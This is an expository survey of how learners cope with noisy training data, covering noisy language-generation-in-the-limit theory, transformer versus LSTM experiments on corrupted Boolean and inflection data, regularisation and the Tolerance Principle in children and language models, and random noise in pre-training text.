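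Identifying the language from examples is often impossible. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every $k$, the set of integers from $-k$ upwards. If the smallest number so far is $-5$, the language could be "from $-5$ upwards" or all integers, and no finite set of examples can show which. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proposed an easier task, in which the learner must, after some finite time, output only new strings that belong to the language. In this example, it can keep naming new positive numbers, which belong to every candidate. They proved that this task is possible for any countable list of languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

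In *Generation from Noisy Examples*, Raman and Raman (2025) let the adversary insert any finite number of false strings without identifying them. Generation remains possible for every countable list of languages. One method is to use only the more recent half of the examples, which eventually contains no false strings because their number is finite.

Noise can, however, make it impossible to guarantee in advance how long learning will take. In Raman and Raman's example, every prime number $p$ has a family consisting of $p$ and the negative numbers $-p, -p^2, -p^3, \dots$, and each candidate language contains every family except one. Without noise, a single example is enough. If the learner sees 7, the language must contain the whole family of 7, so $-49$ and $-343$ are safe outputs. If one example may be false, 7 could be that example, so an adversary can show 2, 3, 5, 7 and any number of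 further primes without ruling out a single language. Two members of the same family would prove that the language contains that family, because at most one of them could be false, but the adversary can delay showing them for as long as it likes.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, studied guarantees in which the waiting time may depend on the language but not on the order of the examples. They found a collection for which such a guarantee exists without noise but fails with one false string. But any collection that can withstand one false string can withstand any finite number. Raman and Raman's results imply that the collection Li and Zhang found must be uncountable, while computer programs can define only countably many languages. Li and Zhang's suggestion that noisy labels fundamentally affect what language models can generate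 therefore seems too strong.

A finite number of errors in an endless stream is very little noise. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many false strings and omissions. It shows that generation remains possible for every countable list of candidates if the share of false strings shrinks towards zero, but fails for some lists at any constant rate. The tolerable error rate also depends on the number of candidates. If no string belongs to all $k$ candidates, every string is an error under at least one of them, so the error rates under the $k$ candidates add up to at least 100%. With fewer than a hundred candidates, these rates can't all be 1% or less, so a learner that knows the error rate is at most 1% can still generate correctly.

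These methods avoid the brittleness of a rule that allows no exceptions. Mehrotra and colleagues lower a language's priority each time its error rate looks too high, but never eliminate it. The true language loses priority only finitely often, while bad candidates keep losing it. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) builds on this method to get a learner whose output barely depends on any single example, and this learner tolerates the same contamination. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) also reduces the weight of languages that conflict with the examples. With $|\mathcal{L}|$ candidates and $M$ false strings, the learner makes at most

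$$2\left(M + \log_2 |\mathcal{L}|\right)$$

mistakes. For 1,024 candidates and five false strings, that is 30.

However, generating valid strings is a weak requirement. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. If the learner must also cover a fixed fraction of the language, the task becomes impossible for some lists, even when the share of false strings shrinks toward zero. It becomes possible if the adversary can't show difficult strings much too early. They suggest that presenting easier text first may help real models cope with noisy data, but their proof is about the order of strings in a game, not the training of a network.

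### What the proofs leave out

An adversary can always choose coherent errors, such as false strings that all belong to one rival language, so the failures at constant noise rates reveal little about scattered typing mistakes. The results also show that some lists of languages cause these failures, but not that English or any other real language is on such a list.

The framework leaves out frequency as well. A string either belongs to the language or doesn't, so if speakers put the adjective last 80% of the time, both orders are valid, but a language model has to learn how often each occurs. The theorems also don't describe how a neural network learns. Their learner's inductive bias is the list of candidates and the order in which it considers them, and nobody has shown which list or order would correspond to a transformer.

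Most of these proofs also assume that there is a correct language to recover. According to *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026), earlier noise models keep a target language and restrict how far the examples may deviate from it. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) drop the target language and draw random examples from any distribution. The learner can instead look for the candidate language that covers the most data. If one of the candidates achieves the best possible coverage, the learner's shortfall shrinks almost exponentially with more examples, but it can shrink arbitrarily slowly if the candidates only approach the best coverage without reaching it.

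Generation is impossible in general under these conditions, because nothing connects the examples to unseen strings. For a finite list of candidates, generation becomes possible if the data can include every string of at least one candidate. But a valid output is now any new string the data source could produce, including a false one.

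## Architectures trained on the same noisy data

Neural networks can memorise labels that have nothing to do with their inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the images in CIFAR-10 random labels. Standard networks fitted almost all of them but scored about 10% on new images, no better than guessing. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised only some of the labels. Accuracy on new images peaked early in training and fell as the networks fitted the noise, which suggests that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found that networks also tolerate heavy label noise if data are plentiful. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits with 100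 random labels for every correct one, so about 11 of every 101 labels gave the right digit, compared with about 10 for each wrong digit. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits. Reaching 90% took about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty.

The architecture mattered too. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a convolutional network scored 91%, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, scored 40%. The most controlled comparisons between transformers and LSTMs use strings of bits instead of pictures or text, so that experimenters can choose the rule and work out the best possible answer to every question.

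### Sensitivity

A Boolean function takes a string of bits and returns true or false. Its sensitivity is the average number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For a function $f$ of $n$ bits,

$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_x\left(f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right),$$

where $x$ is a random string and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped.

Parity, which is true if the number of ones is odd, has the highest possible sensitivity, $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority is true if ones outnumber zeros, so flipping a bit changes the answer only when the others are tied. With five bits, the other four split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, which gives a sensitivity of $5 \times 6/16 \approx 1.9$. A function that always returns the same answer has a sensitivity of 0.

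Sparse functions depend on only a few of their input bits. For example, the parity of four particular bits in a 40-bit string has a sensitivity of 4, but a learner also has to find out which four bits matter.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses sensitivity to measure simplicity bias. Among networks with random weights drawn from a wide range, transformers computed low-sensitivity functions much more often than LSTMs did. About one in 30,000 small random LSTMs computed the parity of five bits, whereas none of 10 million transformers did. With the usual starting weights, both designs had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller.

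They then trained both designs on 1,000 random strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. The transformers learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. Since both fitted the same data perfectly, the difference lies in inductive bias rather than flexibility. Both designs could also memorise random labels on about 65,000 snippets of film reviews.

### Wrong labels

In their main experiments, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on sparse functions with some of the training labels flipped. One task was to compute the parity of four bits in a string of 40, with 30,000 training examples. With 5% to 20% of the labels wrong, transformers scored 100% on clean test data, and their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels. With 10% noise, for example, it levelled off at 90%, so they had learned the rule without fitting the 3,000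 or so wrong labels. In some runs, they began to fit the wrong labels after much longer training. The LSTMs fitted every training label and scored about 50% on the test, which is chance.

The parity result is weak evidence about the effect of noise, however, because the LSTMs failed just as badly when all the labels were correct. Random functions that depend on five bits of a 50-bit string are a better test, since LSTMs learned some of them without noise. With 10% of the labels wrong, LSTMs struggled to exceed 75% accuracy on ten such datasets, while transformers learned all ten functions perfectly. Stronger regularisation, meaning penalties and random disruptions that discourage memorisation, did not help the LSTMs learn sparse parity. It slowed overfitting and eventually stopped them from fitting the data at all.

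Transformers also overfitted when the training set was small. On the four-bit parity task, 2,500 examples could be enough, but every transformer overfitted with 1,000, and deeper ones sometimes did so with 5,000 to 10,000. A thousand examples contain more than enough information to identify the right four bits. There are 91,390 ways to choose four bits out of 40, and each clean example rules out about half the remaining wrong choices, so a learner that considered only four-bit parities would almost always find the right one within thirty examples. By Turney's measure, the transformer's preference for such functions is weak, though evidently stronger than the LSTM's.

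The LSTMs did generalise easily on the parity of all 40 bits, where the transformers struggled. An LSTM can compute full parity by reading the string from left to right and remembering whether the count so far is odd or even. For sparse parity, it must also keep track of its position.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also mixed the two tasks in one dataset of 15,000 strings. The first bit determined whether the label was the parity of the whole string or of four particular bits. Transformers scored nearly 100% on the four-bit task and 50% on the whole-string task, and LSTMs did the reverse. We would expect this result if robustness depends on how well the architecture fits the task, as Li and colleagues proposed for image and graph networks. It is hard to explain if one architecture just has a stronger bias than the other.

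Simplicity bias may not explain the transformers' success either. Bhattamishra and colleagues themselves say that it doesn't directly explain the parity results. The transformers' advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers inserted meaningless symbols that varied the length of the strings. On two sets of film reviews, transformers did not learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs did.

### Wrong inputs

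In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied feature noise instead. They drew random bit strings, computed each string's label and flipped each bit with probability $p$. They trained models on the flipped strings with the original labels, and a model succeeded if it gave the right answers for clean strings. For each flip rate they trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs with different starting weights and settings, because a single failed run could just be bad luck. They mostly used settings that had let at least 70% of the models learn the task without noise.

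The median transformer beat the best of the 300 LSTMs at modest flip rates when the models were trained on 2,000 examples to compute the majority of three or five bits in a string of 20 to 50. The median transformer's accuracy on noisy validation data was close to the highest possible. When the task was to compute the parity of four bits in a string of 20, many runs of both architectures failed, but some transformers learned the function from noisy inputs and almost no LSTMs did.

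These two functions are unusually forgiving. If a model sees a corrupted string, the parity of that string is still the best guess at the original parity, because flips cancel out in pairs. With $k$ relevant bits, the two parities agree with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-2p)^k}{2},$$

which is above one half at every flip rate below 50%, the range that Peters and colleagues used. For four bits and a flip rate of 10%, it is about 70%. A model that has learned parity perfectly will therefore get 30% of its noisy examples wrong, but no other rule would do better. The same is true of majority when the number of relevant bits is odd.

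For most functions, the best predictor for noisy data makes mistakes on clean data. AND, for example, is true only if all of its bits are ones. With three bits and a flip rate of 25%, a noisy 111 has a $0.75^3 \approx 0.42$ chance of having started as 111, so the best guess is "false". Every other string is even less likely to have started as 111. The best predictor for the noisy data therefore answers "false" to everything, which is wrong for one clean string in eight.

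| Flip rate | Chance that 111 was originally 111 | Errors of AND on noisy inputs | Errors of "always false" on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 51% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 42% | 14.5% | 12.5% |

At a flip rate of 20%, AND still makes slightly fewer errors on the noisy data than the constant does. At 25% it makes more, and collecting more data of the same kind only makes this clearer. With label noise, by contrast, if a quarter of the labels are flipped at random and the inputs are intact, "true" is still the most common label for 111. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy with enough data, provided that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes and the error rate is below the limit that Peng and Jin calculated. For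 two classes, that limit is 50%.

A model's probabilities can still reflect a rule that its yes-or-no answers no longer follow. In the 25% case, an ideal model would give "true" a probability of 42% for 111 and at most 14% for any other string. Anyone who knew about the noise could recover AND by lowering the threshold for "true" from 50% to 30%. Peters and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the probabilities still reflect the rule.

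They next trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few bits of a ten-bit string, with bits flipped at rates of up to 30%. Below about 10%, the target function was usually still the best predictor for the noisy data. At higher rates it often wasn't, and the transformers typically failed to learn it. Instead, they learned to predict the noisy data with nearly optimal accuracy and little overfitting.

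In all 3,200 cases, the best noisy predictor was no more sensitive than the target. Peters and colleagues also proved that for a random function of many bits its average sensitivity is about

$$\frac{n}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}\right).$$

The target's sensitivity averages $n/2$. With a flip rate of 25%, the formula gives about $0.30n$, so noise makes the best predictor considerably simpler. Some functions are exceptions, and the pattern can fail if the flips are correlated with each other.

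### A trap for simple learners

The random functions don't show whether simplicity bias does any harm. When some simpler function predicts the noisy data better than the target does, any learner that minimises its training loss will tend to move away from the target, whatever its bias. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a function that is more sensitive than the best predictor of the noisy data but predicts that data almost as well.

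The target function is true when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones, and each bit is flipped with 20% probability. A noisy string with two ones originally had three or four in about 52% of cases, so the best predictor on noisy data also answers "true" for two ones. This predictor is simpler than the target, with a sensitivity of 2.6 compared with 3.5. The target makes only about 0.4 percentage points more errors than the predictor on noisy data, but the predictor is wrong on about 11% of clean strings.

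The transformers approached the simpler function instead of the target. The LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but because they memorised the training data. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the transformers' loss that penalised low sensitivity, and with a suitable weight on this term the transformers learned the target. This supports their explanation, since changing the transformers' preference for low sensitivity changed what they learned from the same data. However, the penalty worked only for a narrow range of weights, and using it required knowing that the target was more complex than the alternative.

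The penalty also failed when the noisy data favoured the wrong function more clearly. For a majority of four bits, with ties counted as true and a flip rate of 32%, the best noisy predictor answers "false" only when it sees four zeros. It beats the true rule by about 2 percentage points on noisy data but is wrong on a quarter of clean strings. Transformers typically failed to learn the true rule across many penalty weights, and their advantage over LSTMs almost disappeared.

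Peters and colleagues conclude that transformers are "particularly ineffective" at learning Boolean functions from noisy inputs. Their results support the claim that transformers are ineffective at high flip rates, but not that they are worse than other architectures. They trained only transformers on the random functions, and LSTMs did no better in the trap experiment.

### From random bits to text

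Bit strings let experimenters separate causes that are mixed together in ordinary text. They can calculate the best predictor, tell memorisation from a wrong generalisation, and repeat a run hundreds of times, changing only the architecture. It would be very hard to show any other way that a model failed because it had correctly learned the noisy data.

But the models are tiny. In the parity task, the median transformer had about 32,500 weights, compared with 124 million for GPT-2, and none of the models had pre-training, which can change a model's inductive bias. Peters and colleagues also allowed up to 1,000 passes through a few thousand examples. This gives a network far more opportunity to memorise individual errors than a large model gets from text it sees once or a few times. These comparisons also don't cover state-space models such as Mamba, which other researchers have compared with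 transformers on corrupted prompts.

Random bits also contain no clues about which of them are wrong, because every string is equally likely. In "the czt sat on the mat", the surrounding letters and words reveal both the error and its correction. For a model that can make such corrections, the effective noise is much lower than the raw error rate. Peters and colleagues suggest that noisy text may hinder models from learning arithmetic, where a single wrong digit can change the answer and the context often doesn't reveal the correct one. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

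### Errors in word forms

The architectures ranked differently in a study of real languages, *An Investigation of Noise in Morphological Inflection* (Wiemerslage, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The study trained models to produce a word form from a dictionary form and a grammatical description, such as "laughed" from "laugh" and "past tense". The training data for German, Icelandic, Russian and Swedish came from a program that grouped words in Bible translations without human help, and the data contained many errors. Some forms had the wrong grammatical label, as if "cried" were marked present tense. Others were assigned to the wrong word, as if "wraps" were a form of "warp".

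Two of the four models were an ordinary LSTM and transformer, which write the new form letter by letter. The other two had a built-in bias towards copying the dictionary form. They were an LSTM with a copying mechanism and an edit model, which changes the dictionary form into the new one step by step through small edits. Wiemerslage and colleagues also made a more varied dataset by keeping the errors but replacing the correct examples with ones from a large database of word forms. The table gives average accuracy over the four languages after training with all the errors.

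| Model | Copying bias | Original data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit model | Yes | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| LSTM with copying | Yes | 27.4% | 45.4% |
| Transformer | No | 24.0% | 46.9% |
| LSTM | No | 23.3% | 47.4% |

On the original data, the models with a copying bias were the most accurate, because the bias made up for the data's lack of variety. To measure robustness, Wiemerslage and colleagues started with only correct examples and added the errors a tenth at a time. On the more varied data, the edit model lost accuracy steadily in every language, sometimes drastically, while the ordinary LSTM lost the least on average. The edit model's final score was similar to the LSTM's only because it started higher. On the original data, adding errors often improved the ordinary LSTM and the transformer, perhaps because many faulty examples still contained real word forms.

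The kind of error helps explain why a preference for copying hurt. If "wraps" appears as a form of "warp", a model that mainly learns what finished words look like still gets a real English verb form to learn from. An edit model has to learn to swap two letters, which is useless for other verbs. The edit model suffered most from examples built on words that don't inflect, such as conjunctions. A bias that suits clean data can therefore be wrong for the errors, and a strong preference for copying gave no general protection from noise.

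The LSTM's advantage over the transformer also depended on how the models were trained. Wiemerslage and colleagues pre-trained each model to fill in missing letters, using only the words in its training set. This barely changed the LSTM's average accuracy but raised the transformer's, and the pre-trained transformer became the most accurate model on the noisy, more varied data.

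## Neural networks compared with children and Bayesian learners

Children also learn from speakers who make mistakes, and they sometimes become more consistent than those speakers. The best-known case is Simon, a deaf boy whom the psychologists Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport studied when he was seven. He learned American Sign Language only from his parents, who had both started after the age of 15 and used many signs inconsistently. *When learners surpass their models* (Mandelshtam and Komarova, 2014) reports that his parents used the correct form roughly 65% to 75% of the time for the parts of signs that express motion and location. Simon's rate was about 20 percentage points higher, similar to that of children who had learned from native signers.

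Psychologists call this regularisation. It makes a language more consistent but not always more correct. Simon's parents used a wrong sign for vehicles 57% of the time on average, and Simon used it 73% of the time. For planes, they used the correct sign only 28% of the time, but Simon used it 67% of the time. Mandelshtam and Komarova point out that a learner who favours the most common form can still learn the correct one if the errors are spread over several wrong forms, each rarer than the correct one. Whether regularising helped Simon therefore depended on whether his parents tended to make the same error.

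### Regularising or matching

When experimenters teach an invented language, they know exactly what each learner has heard. In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (2005), Hudson Kam and Newport taught people a language in which one grammatical feature varied unpredictably. In this and their later work, children tended to regularise such variation, while adults tended to reproduce it as they had heard it.

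Adults also regularise under some conditions. In *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2009), Hudson Kam and Newport taught adults a language in which each noun came with its main determiner (a small word like "the") 60% of the time. Up to 16 "noise" determiners shared the other 40% equally. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, report that adults who had heard two noise determiners, each making up 20% of the input, used the main one with 70% of nouns. Those who had heard 16, each making up 2.5%, used the main one with nearly 90% of nouns, although it was no more common in their input.

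Ferdinand and colleagues measure regularisation as a loss of entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which form a speaker uses. If the noise determiners stay as common as each other, raising the main determiner's share from 60% to 70% with two noise determiners removes 0.19 of 1.37 bits, or 14% of the variation for a given noun. Raising it from 60% to 90% with sixteen noise determiners removes 1.70 of 2.57 bits, or 66%.

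In another experiment, adults regularised less when the noise determiners depended more predictably on the noun. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes the same tendency in both children and adults, who reproduce variation better when it depends on something than when it is unpredictable. Like the short-description learner in the theory of bias and noise, people seem more likely to discard scattered exceptions than patterned ones. But children don't discard all unpredictable variation, as Chen and Schuler (2022) point out, citing research on how children acquire the variation in their own communities.

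One explanation for regularisation is that learners with limited memory lose track of rare forms. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* casts doubt on this as the main cause, because memory limits don't always increase regularisation. Ferdinand and colleagues asked 512 adults to learn either names for objects or the colours of marbles drawn from containers. The adults regularised more when they had to keep track of six items instead of one, and more with words than with marbles. Both factors also affected how well people learned the frequencies, but the regularisation happened when they produced their answers.

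Language models can show a similar gap between what they have learned and what they produce. If the main determiner appears 60% of the time in the input, a model that gives it a probability of 60% has matched that input. But if the program running the model always picks the most probable token, the main determiner will appear 100% of the time, and an experimenter who looks only at the output would see complete regularisation.

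Mandelshtam and Komarova show that a very simple learner can also regularise. It divides $L$ units between two forms and uses each form in proportion to its units. Each time it hears a form, it moves one unit to that form from the other, unless the other has none left. With $L = 10$ and a source that uses one form 70% of the time, their formula predicts that the learner will eventually use that form about 93% of the time. As $L$ grows, this figure approaches 100%, but learning takes longer. A language model trained in the usual way would settle near 70%. Mandelshtam and Komarova describe their learner as having no innate biases. It has no preference for either form, but its update rule favours consistent usage, which is an inductive bias.

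### How many exceptions a rule can survive

The linguist Charles Yang proposed an exact limit on exceptions, called the Tolerance Principle. If a rule could apply to $N$ different items and $e$ of them are exceptions, learners should adopt the rule only if

$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}.$$

The count is of different items, not of how often each one occurs. Above the limit, learners should memorise every item separately.

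Yang's argument compares search times. Suppose a speaker without a rule looks through a memorised list of $N$ words, starting with the most common. If the second word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, the speaker needs about $N/\ln N$ steps on average to find a word. A speaker with a rule first checks the $e$ exceptions and then applies the rule, which takes about $e$ steps for a regular word. The rule saves time if $e$ is smaller than $N/\ln N$.

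According to *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021), the principle has consistently predicted which rules children adopt. If no rule passes, the learner is supposed to divide the items into groups and try again within each group. For example, none of the five German plural endings covers enough nouns to pass, so children would have to look for rules among nouns of the same gender or with similar sounds.

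For $N = 16$ the limit is $16/\ln 16 \approx 5.77$, so a learner should tolerate five exceptions but not six. Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, tested this with 14-month-olds who were not learning Russian. The infants heard three-word Russian sentences, most followed by a version with two of the words swapped. Half the infants heard the first two words swapped (ABC, then BAC), and the others heard the last two swapped (ABC, then ACB). The exceptions were sentences with no second version. After hearing the whole set four times, in about seven minutes, each infant heard new sentences with both kinds of swap. If infants looked longer during the unfamiliar kind, Shi and Emond took this as evidence that the infants had learned the familiar one.

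The table combines their two conditions with three from earlier experiments by Koulaguina and Shi.

| Regular examples | Exceptions | Exceptions allowed | Extra looking time for the unfamiliar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.3 | 1.87 s |
| 8 | 2 | 4.3 | 1.64 s |
| 11 | 5 | 5.8 | 2.30 s |
| 10 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.54 s |
| 8 | 8 | 5.8 | −0.47 s |

Infants learned the rule from 11 examples that followed it and five exceptions, but showed no clear sign of learning it from ten that followed it and six exceptions. A step at the limit also fitted the results from all five conditions better than a straight line did. But the evidence for a sharp step is weak, because each of the two new conditions had only 24 infants, and the data were only about twice as likely if infants did better with five exceptions than with six as if there was no difference.

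The search-time argument doesn't clearly put the limit between five and six exceptions either, because $N/\ln N$ is an approximation that works best for large $N$. With sixteen words, the exact average is 4.73 steps without a rule and 4.67 with a rule and six exceptions, assuming exceptions are as frequent as regular words on average. The rule is still slightly faster, so the infants' failure with six exceptions fits the formula better than the search-time argument behind it.

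Not every learner follows the principle. *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* describes an experiment in which one group learned eight words, four with each of two suffixes. The principle allows at most 3.8 exceptions among eight words, so it predicted that neither suffix would become a general rule. Another group learned twelve words, and the principle predicted that only the suffix on eight of them would become a general rule. The participants' behaviour did not match these predictions.

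*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason to be cautious about infant rule learning in general. It repeated a classic experiment in which infants hear syllable patterns such as "ga ti ti" and then new syllables in the same or a different pattern. The original study reported large effects with 16 infants per experiment. Visser and colleagues analysed data from 650 infants in 30 laboratories and found that the data were about 30 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. This doesn't refute Shi and Emond, because the infants in *ManyBabies 3* were 5 to 12 months old and heard a different kind of rule with no exceptions, but it does make their result from two groups of 24 look less secure.

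### A small transformer on the infants' task

Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested a similar rule on BabyBERTa, a small transformer designed to learn from about as much language as a child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences of random nonsense words. Regular sentences gave three words in the order ABC and then repeated them in the order BAC, while exceptions repeated them in the order ACB. They then tested each model on 1,000 pairs of sentences made from words that were not in the training sentences, and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to BAC than to CAB, an order that never occurred in training.

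When the models saw each sentence four times, they learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, even with no exceptions. When they saw each sentence ten times, they still learned nothing from 1,000 sentences but learned something from 2,000. Repetition helped about as much as new examples, since 4,000 sentences seen ten times gave similar scores to 10,000 seen four times. The Tolerance Principle depends only on the number of different items, so under it repetition should have made no difference.

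Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions grew, and none of six statistical tests showed a significant drop at the principle's limit on exceptions. Many models scored well with more exceptions than the principle allows. Friedman and colleagues found the same gradual decline with a much simpler rule, that a string of 16 binary digits should start with 1. The models could learn this rule from a few hundred examples.

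BabyBERTa therefore needed far more data than the infants but tolerated more exceptions than the principle allows for that much data. A learner can be slow to find a rule and still tolerate many exceptions to it. But the results don't show that BabyBERTa is more tolerant than infants, because the permitted share of exceptions shrinks as $N$ grows, from 36% for 16 sentences to only 11% for 10,000. A network that tolerates 20% exceptions in 10,000 sentences is well above the limit but still tolerates a smaller share than the infants, who learned with 31%.

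A model could also pass the test easily without adopting the rule. If it only learned how often each order occurs, it would give BAC some probability and CAB almost none, so it would choose correctly even if most of the training sentences were exceptions. Comparing Krestnikov's algebra answers in pairs makes a copying model look better than it is in a similar way. With the binary strings, a model that learned only frequencies would choose correctly as long as more than half of the strings started with 1. High accuracy above the limit is therefore consistent with frequency matching, which is what adults usually do.

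Some of the gradual decline may also come from having fewer regular sentences, because Friedman and colleagues kept the total number of sentences fixed and each added exception replaced a regular one. A set of 5,000 sentences with 20% exceptions contains only 4,000 regular sentences, and the models learned nothing from four passes through 4,000 regular sentences even without exceptions.

The 14-month-old infants also had more than a year of experience hearing people talk, while BabyBERTa started with random weights. The infants' exceptions merely lacked a second version, but BabyBERTa's followed a rival rule, which made them coherent errors that the model could learn.

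### Chat models in the role of participants

Large chat models are hard to compare with people because they are trained on far more language than any person encounters. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave a task that Schuler, Yang and Newport had designed for children and adults to two OpenAI models, gpt-4o (released in May 2024) and the reasoning model o3-mini (January 2025). Both are old by 2026 standards, so newer models may behave differently.

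People and models had to learn the plurals of nine nonsense nouns. In one condition, five nouns took the regular ending "-ka" and four took other endings. In the other, three were regular and six were exceptions. The Tolerance Principle allows 4.1 exceptions among nine nouns, so only the first condition should produce a rule. The people saw pictures with sentences, whereas the models read short stories containing the nouns and then filled in blanks. The table shows how often each learner used "-ka" for new nouns.

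| Learner | 5 regular, 4 exceptions | 3 regular, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Frequency of "-ka" in the input | 75.5% | 59.2% |

On average, o3-mini used "-ka" about as often as it appeared in the input, as adults did, but individual runs, like individual adults, often used it every time or hardly at all. Like the children, gpt-4o used "-ka" much less in the second condition, but it used the ending less than half the time even when most nouns were regular. When Ma and Xu asked about the patterns afterwards, gpt-4o never identified "-ka" as the regular ending.

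The children's results fit the Tolerance Principle, but they would also fit a rule that an ending must cover more than half of the nouns, since five out of nine is a majority and three out of nine isn't. The infant experiment separates these explanations better, because ten regular examples out of sixteen are a majority but still weren't enough.

The 15 gpt-4o runs per condition also provide less data than 15 independent runs would. Ma and Xu ran each of three story orderings five times at a temperature of 0, which makes the model pick its most probable token, so the five runs of each ordering should be nearly identical. The nonsense words came from a published study, so they could have been in either model's training data.

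On a second task, both models read 24 grammatical sentences from an invented language with no exceptions, then judged new ones. Human participants quickly learned the basic word order. But o3-mini labelled nearly all the new sentences ungrammatical, including the correct ones, and its explanations often described looking for exact matches with the examples. It thus generalised very little from consistent sentences, though it had behaved most like an adult when plurals were inconsistent. Either model would be hard to place on a single scale from weak to strong bias.

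### Giving a network a Bayesian learner's bias

McCoy and Griffiths built their strongly biased but flexible network by giving an LSTM a Bayesian learner's prior, which let them change the bias without changing the network's design. The Bayesian learner builds artificial languages from a small set of operations, such as joining symbols, choosing between them and repeating them. In one such language, strings start with A, continue with one or more Cs and end in F or B. The prior gives higher probability to languages that take fewer operations to describe.

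The transfer works as follows:

1. Draw a language at random from the Bayesian model, and draw a training set and a test set of strings from that language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training set.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test set.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.
5. Repeat with many other languages.

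This form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, gives the network starting weights from which it can quickly learn any language that the Bayesian model considers likely. Ordinary pre-training, including on synthetic text, also changes a network's biases, but only as a side effect of learning to predict the text. McCoy and Griffiths found that it worked poorly for transferring the Bayesian model's biases. The transfer was also less effective with transformers than with LSTMs.

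They then tested the network on 56 formal languages left out of the meta-learning, with between 1 and 10,000 example strings for each. The network needed nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner designed for such languages, while an identical LSTM with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. The new network was also much faster than the Bayesian learner, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with between a minute and a week.

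The effect on English was smaller. On 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, the network reached a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary LSTM, a difference of only 0.004 nats. With a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, the perplexities were 51.2 and 57.4, a difference of 0.11 nats. This is what one would expect of a soft bias, which matters most when data are scarce. The largest networks, however, benefited little when the data were very scarce. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that these networks need a certain amount of English to adapt a bias that came from artificial languages.

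The transferred bias also changed what the network learned from the full text. The network usually processed deeply nested phrases better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which fits a bias towards languages with repetition. It also tended more strongly to predict that a sentence it had just seen would occur again.

These experiments measure how many examples a network needs, and they used only valid strings, so they don't test robustness to noise. The stronger bias might help the network ignore a few invalid strings, but it might also lead the network to learn a simple language that includes them, especially if they follow a pattern. Experimenters could test this directly with the same method by corrupting the training strings and keeping the test strings clean. The starting weights would then adapt to the kind of noise in the training sets, and the experimenters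 could check whether the resulting bias still helped with a different kind.

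## Random corruption in pre-training text

Web text contains gibberish from decoding errors, neglected websites and anti-scraping measures. Developers filter out much of it, but not all. To find out how the rest affects a model, researchers add a known amount of random noise to fairly clean text and pre-train a model on it from scratch.

### Random targets in ordinary sentences

When Peng and Jin made half of GPT-2's prediction targets random, its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59 nats. Nearly all of this rise could have come from the model assigning half of its probability to random tokens. If a share $e$ of the targets is random, assigning that share of the probability to random tokens adds at most $-\ln(1-e)$ nats to the loss on clean text, which is 0.69 nats when half the targets are random. Peng and Jin's runs on a fixed training budget allow the same comparison at lower noise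 levels.

| Share of random targets | Loss on clean text | Measured rise | Rise from reserved probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.87 | – | – |
| 9% | 2.98 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 3.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 33% | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 3.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

At every noise level, reserved probability could explain more than 80% of the rise in loss. The rest is at most about 0.09 nats, and some of it probably comes from the smaller amount of clean text in the budget. The random targets therefore seem to have made the model less confident without teaching it much that is false about English. A direct test of this would be to subtract the reserved share from the model's probabilities, rescale them and measure the loss again.

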